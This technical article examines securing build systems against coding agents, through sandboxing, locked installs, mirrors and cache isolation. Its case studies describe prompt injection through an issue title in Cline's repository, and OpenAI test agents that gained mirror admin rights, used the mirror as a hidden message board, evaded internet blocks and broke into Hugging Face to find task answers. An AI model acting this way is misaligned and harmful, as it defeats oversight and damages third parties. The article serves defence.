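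The agent can instead edit the environment description on a branch of the repository, changing the compiler's version and hash. The service that builds environments uses only the merged description, so the edit has no effect until a person approves it. The reviewer can check where the compiler comes from, whether the hash matches the one its distributor publishes, and whether the agent changed anything else. After the merge, the service builds a new image for both the laptops and the CI servers. Reverting the edit undoes the upgrade. With Nix, projects that still need GCC 12 keep using it from its own folder.

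The second route is slower because the agent may wait hours for a reviewer and, in a container image, every layer above the changed one needs rebuilding. To avoid wasting the reviewer's time, the agent can first try GCC 14 in a throwaway container and attach the build result to its request.

The delay seems worth accepting for a compiler, because upgrades are infrequent and affect everything built afterwards. The review establishes which compiler the team chose, and the hash ensures that every machine gets the same file, but neither confirms that the file matches its source code.

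### Holding changes back with YoloFS

Read-only rules don't help with files the agent has to change. For those, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. When a command modifies a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate area and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. With this method, called staging, the agent sees the modified files and can build and test with them, while the originals stay on the disk. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and either commits or discards the changes, which the agent cannot do itself.

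YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them.

Some accesses can't be undone, such as reading a password, so YoloFS also has rules for individual paths. A team could make the compiler's folder read-only and require the user's approval for any write to the lockfile. A command that tries to write to the lockfile then pauses, and YoloFS blocks the write if the user doesn't respond.

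Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Codex asked for approval each time, but its prompts did not indicate the damage. With YoloFS, the same Claude model detected the unwanted changes and reversed them in 8 tasks. In the other three, it accepted them because they seemed to fit the job. In one, an installation script replaced the project's configuration with production defaults, and Claude treated this as normal for an installation. YoloFS still held those changes back so the user could reject them.

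Those three failures are the most worrying for a toolchain because a modified library looks normal after an install, whereas deleted source code looks wrong after a packaging command. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. In a separate performance test on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, a list nobody will read in full. A reviewer would have to filter out the expected build output and look first at changes to tools, dependencies and settings.

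People may pay more attention to one review than to a stream of prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan simply because they'd prefer a different design, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Developers who turn off these protections often do so because a restricted agent keeps stopping or failing. Zhong and colleagues measured this on 112 routine file tasks, such as copying, deleting or searching, some of them outside the project folder.

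| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate. Codex did just as well with an ordinary sandbox, although it needed 1.8 tool calls per task against Claude Code's 1.0, because it often tried a command inside the sandbox and then had to repeat it outside. The main evidence for the objection comes from Gemini CLI. Most of its failures came from a fixed rule against access outside the project, and it completed only 55% of the tasks that required such access. A limit can therefore make an agent much less useful when it blocks legitimate work and allows no other way to do it. Codex and YoloFS did allow another way, and their limits barely reduced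 the number of tasks completed.

These were single file operations, and the test program approved every request, so the results don't measure how much a sandbox slows down a long job with many dependencies. In the kernel test, which is a little closer to such a job, YoloFS ran the build and edits at about the speed of an ordinary filesystem and took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit the changes.

Much of the frustration is with permission prompts, and write limits let a team have fewer of them. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking because the operating system contains them. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though people who chose auto mode may already have been heavier users. Anthropic instructs users who switch off permission prompts altogether to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual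 machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program.

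## Letting an agent install dependencies

A sandbox that protects the compiler still has to let the package manager write somewhere, so an agent can bring other people's code into a project even when everything outside the project is read-only. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the photo service show when and where each picture was taken. The obvious solution is to install a package that reads this information from the image file. When the agent writes the install command, it chooses the package's name, the version and, unless a setting determines it, the registry. A mistake in any of these can put hostile code on the machine. An install script may run that code immediately; otherwise, it runs when the tests first load the package.

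Some installs happen without an install command. Before running a project script, pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, checks whether `node_modules` is up to date and by default installs whatever is missing, according to pnpm's *Build Settings*. An agent that adds a dependency to `package.json` and then runs the tests through pnpm therefore installs a package.

People are careless about installs too. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and hardly anyone reads all that code. They argue that the brief pause before pressing Enter has still given people some protection, because they may notice a misspelled name or a strange address. Agents remove that pause, but the study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much the pause helped.

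### Which bad packages agents notice

In tests published in July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf built small Python projects whose documentation, settings or error messages would lead to a bad install. They gave each agent the same plain request to set up the project, without mentioning security. The twelve scenarios fell into five classes: misleading names, untrusted sources, vulnerable versions, altered configuration, and misleading program output. They tested nine combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, Codex and Cursor. An agent got credit only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything, because a warning after an install script has run comes too late.

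The table adds up the runs of all nine combinations for most of the scenarios.

| Problem in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it | Combinations that caught it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 7 |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 3 |
| List of 377 misspelled names | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Extra registry that also replaces a common package | 55 of 90 | 5 |
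| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Untrusted registry at a public address | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Extra registry hidden in the dependency list | 25 of 90 | 1 |
| Build file that points pip to another registry | 30 of 90 | 2 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 |
| Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 9 |

Agents were good at spotting bad package names but much worse at spotting bad sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have seen many misspelled packages in security advisories, whereas companies routinely add extra registries for ordinary reasons. Every Claude Code and Copilot combination caught the extra registry that replaces a common package, so Bagmar and Saraf's summary that agents miss source attacks "almost everywhere" is a little too strong. The extra-registry attack works because pip looks in both registries and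 takes the highest version it finds, so a registry added for one internal package can also supply a false copy of a public one.

The results depended on the program running the model as well as on the model itself. Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot. With the public address, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in no Claude Code runs and in all 10 Copilot runs. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's better result to its pause before each command, and Copilot's to security advice in its built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but switching programs changes the instructions, tools and approval steps together, so the test can't separate their effects.

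None of the agents refused to install a vulnerable version. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 43 of its 60 runs, always after installing. A late warning still has some value, since the flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it and the developer can change the version before release. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable packages per package manager, pip and Cargo (Rust's package manager) printed no warning, and neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned a problem. npm prints a report after installing, which Opus relayed all 20 times and GPT-5.5 relayed once.

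A few tests on npm and Cargo gave similar results for sources. Opus refused an untrusted npm registry at a public address, but in the other registry tests the package's code ran before any agent objected. Most attacks had only one example and newer models have since come out, so the exact rates won't apply to a current agent, but the differences between names, sources and versions are large enough to guide the choice of safeguards.

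Warning an agent helped it detect only the danger that the warning named. As warnings about package sources became more specific, three Codex models' detection of the hidden registry rose from 0% to 93%, but their detection of a vulnerable version stayed at 0%. An instruction about versions raised Sonnet's detection of the same vulnerable version from 2 of 10 runs to all 10.

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks a `pip install` command before it runs. It looks for package names very close to popular ones, missing or very new packages, unknown registries and known vulnerabilities. It stopped 10 of the 11 scenarios it targeted and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. They note that they tested it on the attacks they had built it to stop. It checks only `pip install` commands, so an agent can bypass it by running `uv sync`, which installs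 packages with uv, a newer Python package manager.

### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an outsider registers one of these names, later installs bring in the outsider's code. In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) found over 205,000 distinct invented names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to the summary in *YUL*, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by the better models were invented.

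Those models wrote code without trying to install anything. An agent that tries to install an unregistered name gets an error and can correct itself. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's Cargo tests, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 avoided a misspelled package only because nobody had registered it, so the build failed. They would probably have installed it if someone had registered it.

There seems to be no comparable rate for current models, but the limited newer evidence is encouraging. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used a well-known package without naming it in the documentation, and all seven picked the right name in every run. Al Hasan and Biswas found only one invented package in the user reports they studied. Lookups don't completely solve the problem. *YUL* cites an August 2026 study in which giving models retrieved reference material reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations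 of model and programming language.

Checking that a package exists stops an invented name only until someone registers it. A list of approved packages keeps working afterwards.

### An approved mirror

Agents are poor at judging sources, so the most useful safeguard is probably to prevent them from choosing where packages come from. The organisation runs a mirror that serves only packages it has approved, and a network rule blocks the agent from every other registry.

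Setting the mirror's address in a configuration file isn't enough, because an agent can override it for a single command or for the whole project. According to npm's *Config*, a command-line option overrides every file, and the project's file overrides the user's and the machine's. pnpm also reads registry addresses from a file in the repository. It ignores those that contain environment variables, because a malicious project could use them to send secrets to its own server, but it still accepts plain addresses. The network rule applies whichever setting the agent changes. With pip, the mirror should replace the public registry, because adding the mirror as an extra registry would again let the highest version win, whichever registry it came from.

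Some dependencies come from a Git repository or a file at any web address instead of a registry, and so can their own dependencies. npm 12 stopped following both kinds of link by default, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The restriction on Git also closes a gap in script blocking. GitHub explains that a package fetched through Git could include settings that replaced the Git program, and so run code even when the user had turned install scripts off. pnpm allows such links for packages that the project lists itself, but not for the packages those depend on.

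The main drawback is the work of approving packages, because one new package may require dozens of others. A team can reduce this work by having a person approve only the packages the project lists directly and checking the rest automatically for age and known malware. The mirror also becomes an attractive target, so the agent must not have access to its credentials.

### Installing only what the lockfile lists

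An agent that only builds and tests code doesn't need to choose packages, so it can use a locked install such as `npm ci`. Adding a package then becomes a separate request.

| Tool | Locked install | Code from packages during installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | `npm ci` | Skipped unless the project has approved it |
| pnpm 12 | `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` | Blocked until approved; an unreviewed script makes the install fail |
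| pip | `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` | Can run; `--only-binary :all:` prevents this |
| uv | `uv sync --locked` | Can run when uv builds a package from source; `--no-build` prevents this |
| Cargo | `cargo build --locked` | Build scripts run when Cargo compiles the package |

pnpm, uv and Cargo record hashes in their lockfiles, as npm does. pip needs more setup because by default it doesn't check for remote tampering, as its *Secure installs* documentation states. With the `--require-hashes` option, pip compares each download with a hash in the requirements file and stops the install if any package lacks one. This is inconvenient for developers, but it prevents an agent from quietly adding an unchecked package to an otherwise checked list.

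A locked install reproduces whatever is in the lockfile, including a bad package that an agent added the day before. pnpm reduces this risk by rechecking every entry in an existing lockfile against its rules on release age and sources. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, this check is meant for lockfiles that a contributor wrote under weaker rules than the CI server enforces. An agent on a laptop is such a contributor. Turning on `trustLockfile` disables the check, so that setting should stay off wherever agents can edit the lockfile.

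### Turning install scripts off

pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, and npm followed eighteen months later, by Robert's dates. The two tools behave differently when they find a script that nobody has reviewed. pnpm makes the install fail. npm prints a warning, skips the script and carries on. In the photo service, npm would leave the C++ code uncompiled, and the error would appear only when the service tried to load the missing file. An agent looking into that error could easily waste time on the wrong cause. Setting `strict-allow-scripts` to true makes npm fail at once.

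npm ties each approval to one version by default, so an update needs a new approval. That matters because an attacker who takes over a trusted package can put a harmful script in its next release. In pnpm, an approval by name alone covers all versions from the default registry, but a team can list exact versions instead.

These settings protect the machine against packages better than they protect it against the agent. pnpm has an option that approves a package's script in the same command that installs it, and npm has one that runs every script regardless of approvals. npm 12 can also load an extension file, `.npm-extension.mjs`, from the project's main folder during an install. The agent can write that file, which needs no approval because the approval list covers only dependencies. The `--ignore-scripts` option turns off both the extension and the dependencies' scripts.

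Cargo's build scripts are harder to block without disrupting ordinary work, because many Rust packages need them to compile. The practical protection is to compile in the same sandbox as the project's other builds and tests, without network access or credentials.

### Waiting before using a new release

Companies that scan registries usually find malicious releases quickly. One of pnpm's pages says the registry removes most of them within an hour, while pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says "within hours". A package manager that ignores very new releases therefore avoids most malicious ones without having to detect them.

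pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, which came out in April 2026. The default is weaker than it sounds. If every version that fits the project's requirements is less than a day old, pnpm installs one anyway. Setting `minimumReleaseAge` explicitly, even to the same 1,440 minutes, makes the install fail instead. pnpm also skips the check when a registry doesn't report release dates, and some mirrors leave them out. A team could install everything through its own mirror, believe that the waiting period applied, and have no waiting period at all. Setting `minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime` to false turns missing dates into an error.

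npm has no waiting period unless the user sets `min-release-age` to a number of days. pip gained a related option, `--uploaded-prior-to`, in January 2026. It excludes packages uploaded after a chosen date, as ichard26 (2026), in *What's new in pip 26.0*, describes. uv's `exclude-newer` setting also works by date. A mirror can apply one delay to every tool, including Cargo, and an agent can't shorten it with a command-line option.

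Malicious releases can still be discovered if everybody waits to install them, because victims don't make most of the discoveries and scanning companies examine new releases without waiting for anyone to install them. The delay gives less protection against malicious code that scanners miss and that stays inactive for weeks.

### Malware databases

*YUL* describes programs such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, which wrap the package manager and block any package listed in a malware database. They suit agents because they need no judgement from the model and rarely interrupt normal work. They can't stop a malicious release before somebody adds it to the database, so they work best with a waiting period that allows time for this.

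A wrapper also protects only the installs that go through it. An agent that calls the package manager in another way, or uses one that the wrapper doesn't support, may bypass the check. Running the same check on the mirror avoids this.

### Reviewing lockfile changes

A person should look at lockfile changes before they reach a release build. Reading every line isn't realistic, because one added package can change hundreds of them. A few kinds of change deserve attention, and a script can pick them out:

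- a package that is new to the project, particularly one that the task doesn't explain;
- a download address on a different server;
- a new hash for a version that hasn't changed, since a published version should keep the same content;
- a package that has gained an install script.

The reviewer also needs to see changes to files that can weaken the other safeguards, including npm's script approvals in `package.json`, registry addresses in `.npmrc`, and the exceptions in `pnpm-workspace.yaml`. A repository can require a named person to approve these changes. Documentation also deserves some care. Most of Bagmar and Saraf's attacks needed only an edited setup guide or dependency list, and they warn that teams often merge documentation changes automatically.

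Review is less effective against a malicious release of a legitimate package. When attackers compromised TanStack, a reviewer would have seen a familiar name. A reviewer can't tell from the version number and hash in a lockfile that an attacker controls the maintainer's account or build system. pnpm has an optional check for one sign of this. With `trustPolicy` set to `no-downgrade`, it rejects a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases of the same package.

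### Why agents choose old versions

Agents also pick poor versions when nobody is misleading them. A model's information about versions comes from its training data, which ends months before anyone uses the model. *YUL*, published in November 2026, measured how often this happens by giving two agents 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without naming a package, and each agent tried it three times. The table shows how often an agent that declared the expected package chose an outdated version, meaning one that rules out the latest release.

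| Package system | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the total. Without it, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Agents did well where a command such as `npm install` looked up the newest version, and badly where they had to type a version from memory. Some old versions were deliberate. Both agents chose an older Go library because the newer ones needed a later version of Go than the machine had, which seems like good judgement.

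The GitHub Actions result still matters for a toolchain because actions, which are reusable steps that a CI server downloads and runs, often have access to the whole build. The agents identified actions by labels such as `v4`, which their owners can point to different code at any time.

*YUL* introduces a tool that checks each dependency version before the agent can save it. The tool reads the dependency list the agent is about to write, looks up the newest releases in the registry, and blocks the change if a version is outdated or a package doesn't exist. The agent then receives the correct version and tries again. With this check, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. For GitHub Actions, the tool also replaces the version tag, which can be moved to different code, with the hash of a specific commit, and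 this may matter more than getting the newer version.

The paper says the tool "guarantees" that agents never use outdated dependencies, but its results include five failures. In two, the tool didn't read an unusual part of a Cargo file. In a third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek ignored the tool's message as a possible prompt injection because the suggested version numbers were unfamiliar. Claude Code avoids this by telling the model that such messages come from the user. A safeguard that gives an agent instructions must identify itself in a way the agent can trust and outsiders can't copy.

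### Updating quickly or waiting

Always installing the newest release conflicts with waiting for malicious releases to be found. In the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library for working with language models, people downloaded malicious versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours, according to Bagmar and Saraf. During those hours, a check that requires the newest release could have rejected the older, safe version and directed the agent to install the malicious one. A team that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious versions entirely. Attackers also published more than 286 malicious versions across 57 Mastra packages on 17 June 2026, by Robert's count.

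There is also a strong argument for updating quickly. *YUL* cites a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems, and an August 2026 essay arguing that the growing number of newly found vulnerabilities calls for faster updates. When a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw, and a team that waits to update remains exposed to it. According to npm, if the waiting period blocks a fix that `npm audit fix` would install, the tool keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error. An agent may then ignore the error and leave the vulnerability in place, or turn off the waiting period for every package.

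Waiting periods also disrupt routine updates. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a project that depends on a package with new versions almost daily. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, kept proposing versions that were too new for pnpm to accept, so the CI builds failed.

A short wait still seems right as the default. A February 2026 survey cited in *YUL* found that the median dependency in production services was 278 days behind its latest major version. Waiting one day adds very little risk by comparison and is long enough to avoid attacks like the one on LiteLLM. A week is harder to justify, since most of the protection comes in the first few hours. The two rules can work together if the version check requires the newest release that has passed the waiting period.

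Urgent fixes need an exception to the waiting period. A person should approve it after confirming that the release is the announced fix. pnpm can exempt one exact version, and an optional setting removes the exemption once the project stops using that version. npm exempts a package by name, so every later release also skips the wait until somebody deletes the entry.

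## Separating caches and package mirrors between runs

Release delays and hash checks protect a build from bad packages on public registries, but they do less against a file that another job has changed in the organisation's own cache or mirror. Teams share these services to save time, so an agent working on a minor task may be able to alter files that a release build will use. In February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, whose issue-handling agent shared a cache with its release job. A few months later, OpenAI's agents took control of a package mirror that many separate runs shared, then broke into another company's systems.

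### How a cache key selects a stored result

A cache key is a label under which a CI job stores a folder, and a later job that supplies the same key gets that folder back. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running CI jobs, a project's developers write the key, usually as fixed text followed by the hash of one or more files.

According to GitHub, the cache first searches the current branch for an entry with exactly the requested key. If there is none, it searches for an entry whose key begins with the requested text, and then for matches to a list of alternatives called `restore-keys`. If nothing on the current branch matches, it repeats the search on the default branch, which normally holds the project's reviewed code. It also checks that the entry has the same folder path and compression method, but it doesn't check whether the stored files are right for the build, so developers have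 to include everything that could change the result in the key.

Suppose the photo service's CI job caches its compiled image-processing file and runs the compiler only when the cache has no matching file. The developers build the cache key from a hash of the lockfile. The team then upgrades the CI machines from GCC 12 to GCC 14 because GCC 12 miscompiled one of the image routines. The lockfile lists npm packages but not the compiler version, so its hash stays the same.

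| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | GCC 12 | GCC 14 |
| Key made from the lockfile alone | `photo-3f9a` | `photo-3f9a` |
| What the job does | Compiles and stores the file | Restores Monday's file |
| Key made from all inputs | `photo-71c2` | `photo-b80e` |
| What the job does | Compiles and stores the file | Finds no match and compiles again |

With the lockfile key, Tuesday's build succeeds and the machine has GCC 14, but the service still contains the faulty file from GCC 12. This happens without an attack or any misbehavior by an agent, and the developers would probably conclude that the upgrade hadn't fixed the bug.

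To make a key that covers all inputs, the job hashes each input, joins the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the result:

key = hash(source, lockfile, compiler, linker, system libraries, build script, compiler flags, machine type)

Nix calculates its store paths similarly. The compiler's part should come from the contents of its files rather than from a name like "GCC 14". A team that builds in a container can use the image's hash, which covers the compiler, linker and system libraries.

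The drawback is that the job compiles more often, because any change to the image produces a new key, even a change to a tool the compiler never uses. Developers may then add a fallback such as `photo-` to `restore-keys` to speed it up again. That would bring back the original problem, because on Tuesday the job would find no exact match and restore Monday's file. Fallbacks are reasonable for npm's download cache, because npm checks each package against the lockfile, but they're a bad idea for compiled files that nothing checks.

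### Content hashes and who may write

A complete cache key prevents honest mistakes, but an agent can still store a false file under the correct key. Anyone who knows the inputs can calculate the key, and an open-source project's inputs are public.

A cache can name each file after the hash of its content, so that whoever retrieves the file can detect a substitute. This works well for downloaded packages, because the lockfile already contains the expected hash. It's harder for compiled files, because nobody knows the hash of the output until somebody has run the compiler. The cache therefore needs a record of which inputs produced which output hash, and a false record is as harmful as a false file. Content hashes still help, because the team has to protect only a short list of records instead of many gigabytes of files. The team can sign those records, and two builders can compare theirs.

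Someone has to decide who may write the cache records. A sensible rule is that less trusted jobs may read what more trusted jobs have stored, but never the other way round.

| Job | May read from | May write to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run, or a test of unreviewed changes | The shared cache and its own temporary cache | Its own temporary cache, which the team deletes afterwards |
| Build of reviewed code on a clean CI machine | The shared cache | The shared cache |
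| Release build | No cache, or one that only release builds can write to | The release cache, if there is one |

An agent shouldn't write to the shared cache, even when it's working on reviewed code, because it may also have read text from an outsider. It loses little speed, since it can still read everything trusted builds have stored. SLSA likewise requires isolation between builds at its higher levels.

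When the security researcher Adnan Khan described GitHub's cache in *Clinejection* (2026), it didn't separate jobs by trust. Any job could read and write the cache with whatever keys it chose, even if its configuration never mentioned caching, and all jobs that started from the default branch shared one set of entries. Scheduled releases and jobs that respond to new issues both start from the default branch, so they shared these entries. A team with an issue-handling agent can keep the two apart by running the agent from a separate repository or by not using a cache for releases.

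### How the Cline release happened

Cline added an agent to its repository on 21 December 2025 to sort and answer new issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. The job also copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions, which made prompt injection easy.

The job's permissions looked fairly safe. It could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache with the nightly job that published a preview version of Cline and held the publishing tokens.

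Khan tested the first part of the attack on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, the agent followed an instruction in the title to install a package, whose install script could then run any code. An attacker could have used this to place a false entry in the cache, then waited for the nightly job to restore it.

Two apparent safeguards didn't help. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but a job can fill the cache until GitHub deletes a genuine entry, then reuse its key. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. The nightly job also reinstalled `node_modules` with `npm ci`, but a restored entry can change files outside that folder, including the files that a later step of the same job runs.

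Cline's production releases didn't use the cache, and they needed a maintainer's approval. These precautions weren't enough, because the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and production releases of its command-line program.

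Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and got no answer despite several more attempts, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. Cline then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials, and he told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. Testing whether npm still accepted the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

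On 17 February, eight days after the disclosure, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an added install script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the editor extensions weren't affected. Cline called the addition benign, but the same token would have let the outsider publish anything.

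Neither account proves how the outsider got the token. Khan found failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool he had published for research. He considers the issue-handling agent the most obvious way in, but he isn't certain. Cline's account confirms that this route existed.

Cline has since stopped using caches in publishing jobs that hold release credentials, as Khan had recommended. He wrote that for release builds, "integrity is more important than saving a few minutes of build ...". He also advised limiting the issue agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and giving nightly releases their own package name and account. According to The Hacker News, Cline has also changed its npm publishing to support OpenID Connect, which lets a job prove its identity without a stored token. This removes the kind of credential that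 Cline failed to revoke, but a poisoned cache could still alter a release during the build.

### How OpenAI's agents took over a package mirror

OpenAI ran many of its training and test environments without direct internet access. It let agents install packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package mirror, which OpenAI hosted itself and which could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, many of these runs shared an Artifactory credential that allowed them to write files.

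The first known file from an agent dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting any flaw, which turned the mirror into what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to outside websites through the mirror, and they used the board to share what they had learned.

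Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the unauthorised internet access, but the runs continued. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials. They created two administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

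Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity caused an outage. Responders investigating it the next day found the extra accounts and plugins. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flawed function and built a new server. Replacing the server also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

On 8 July the agents reached the internet again through the new mirror and set up a new message channel by creating folders with messages in their names. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the agent that started this channel sent its requests without logging in. Removing the shared credential hadn't been enough, because the new server accepted some writes from anyone.

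The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They wanted answers to their test tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They got in by combining Hugging Face users' credentials, which they found already exposed on the internet, with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a day after a new alarm.

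One part of the incident was a clear case of cache poisoning, although it didn't contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. Beginning on 9 July, an agent made the mirror fetch a container image that the agents controlled and store it under a trusted image's name. The agent was trying to get its target machine to run the false image, which would have completed its task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any job downloaded the image. At a company that keeps its standard build image on such a mirror, the same substitution could give every later build a different compiler. Jobs that request the image by content hash instead of by name would reject the substitute.

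### Why the agents kept going

The tests were part of ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part, so the figures don't separate the effect of having an unsolved task from the effect of working longer.

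The earlier events support the same conclusion. The first note came from an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach. A few days before that, an agent with a spreadsheet task that linked to blocked web pages had tried to reach the internet through the mirror. Neither task was about hacking. A coding agent can easily face the same problem when a build needs a package the mirror doesn't have. It should be able to report the missing package and stop, and the team should count that as an acceptable result.

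These agents differed from ordinary coding agents. OpenAI had turned off the production safeguards to measure what the models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part with reduced safeguards. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, far more than a normal development team would use.

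OpenAI replies that its usual safeguards would have caught much of this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving the model the production Codex instructions and harness reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the earlier level. Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion.

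Those results suggest that a company using Codex in the normal way faces a much smaller risk, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when runs share a mirror. If one run in ten would attack the mirror without the safeguards, a company that starts 10,000 runs with them would still expect about ten attacks, and one success could leave a working method for all the other runs. An alarm is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on call in June did not.

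### Access to the mirror

Both incidents began with access that somebody had granted on purpose. Most of the protection therefore comes from giving each run less of it.

Each run should have its own credential, which expires when the run ends. An administrator can then use the mirror's log to trace each request to a run, and can cut off one run without stopping the rest. Publishing jobs should also have separate credentials. Cline's nightly job, for example, should have held a token that could publish only nightly versions. Separate credentials don't prevent runs from exchanging information, though, because two accounts can still write to the same folder.

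Agents need read-only access to the package mirror, but a typical mirror downloads and stores a package when somebody first requests it, so a run that can only read can still cause a write. The substituted container image got into OpenAI's mirror through such a request. An approved mirror avoids this if a separate process fetches every package in advance and the mirror refuses requests for anything else. The administrator should also try writing to the mirror from inside an agent's environment, both with the run's credential and without one.

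Runs also shouldn't be able to see one another's activity. An agent installing a package needs to fetch it by name and version, but doesn't need to browse upload folders or read the mirror's logs. OpenAI's agents came across the first notes while exploring the mirror. Earlier agents had left material for forging administrator credentials in parts of the cache anyone could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found it and used it to regain control. After a break-in, the team has to replace the mirror's signing keys and inspect its stored files, because removing the intruder's accounts leaves both in place.

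Finally, the mirror shouldn't give agents a route to the internet. OpenAI blocked its agents' direct internet access but gave them a server that could make requests for them. A team can avoid this by splitting the work between two machines. One fetches packages from a short list of registries, and agents can't contact it. The other serves the approved files to agents and has no internet connection. A firewall outside both machines should enforce this, so that an agent still can't reach the internet if it takes over the serving machine. This setup delays access to new packages and adds a second machine to maintain.

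### Patching the mirror

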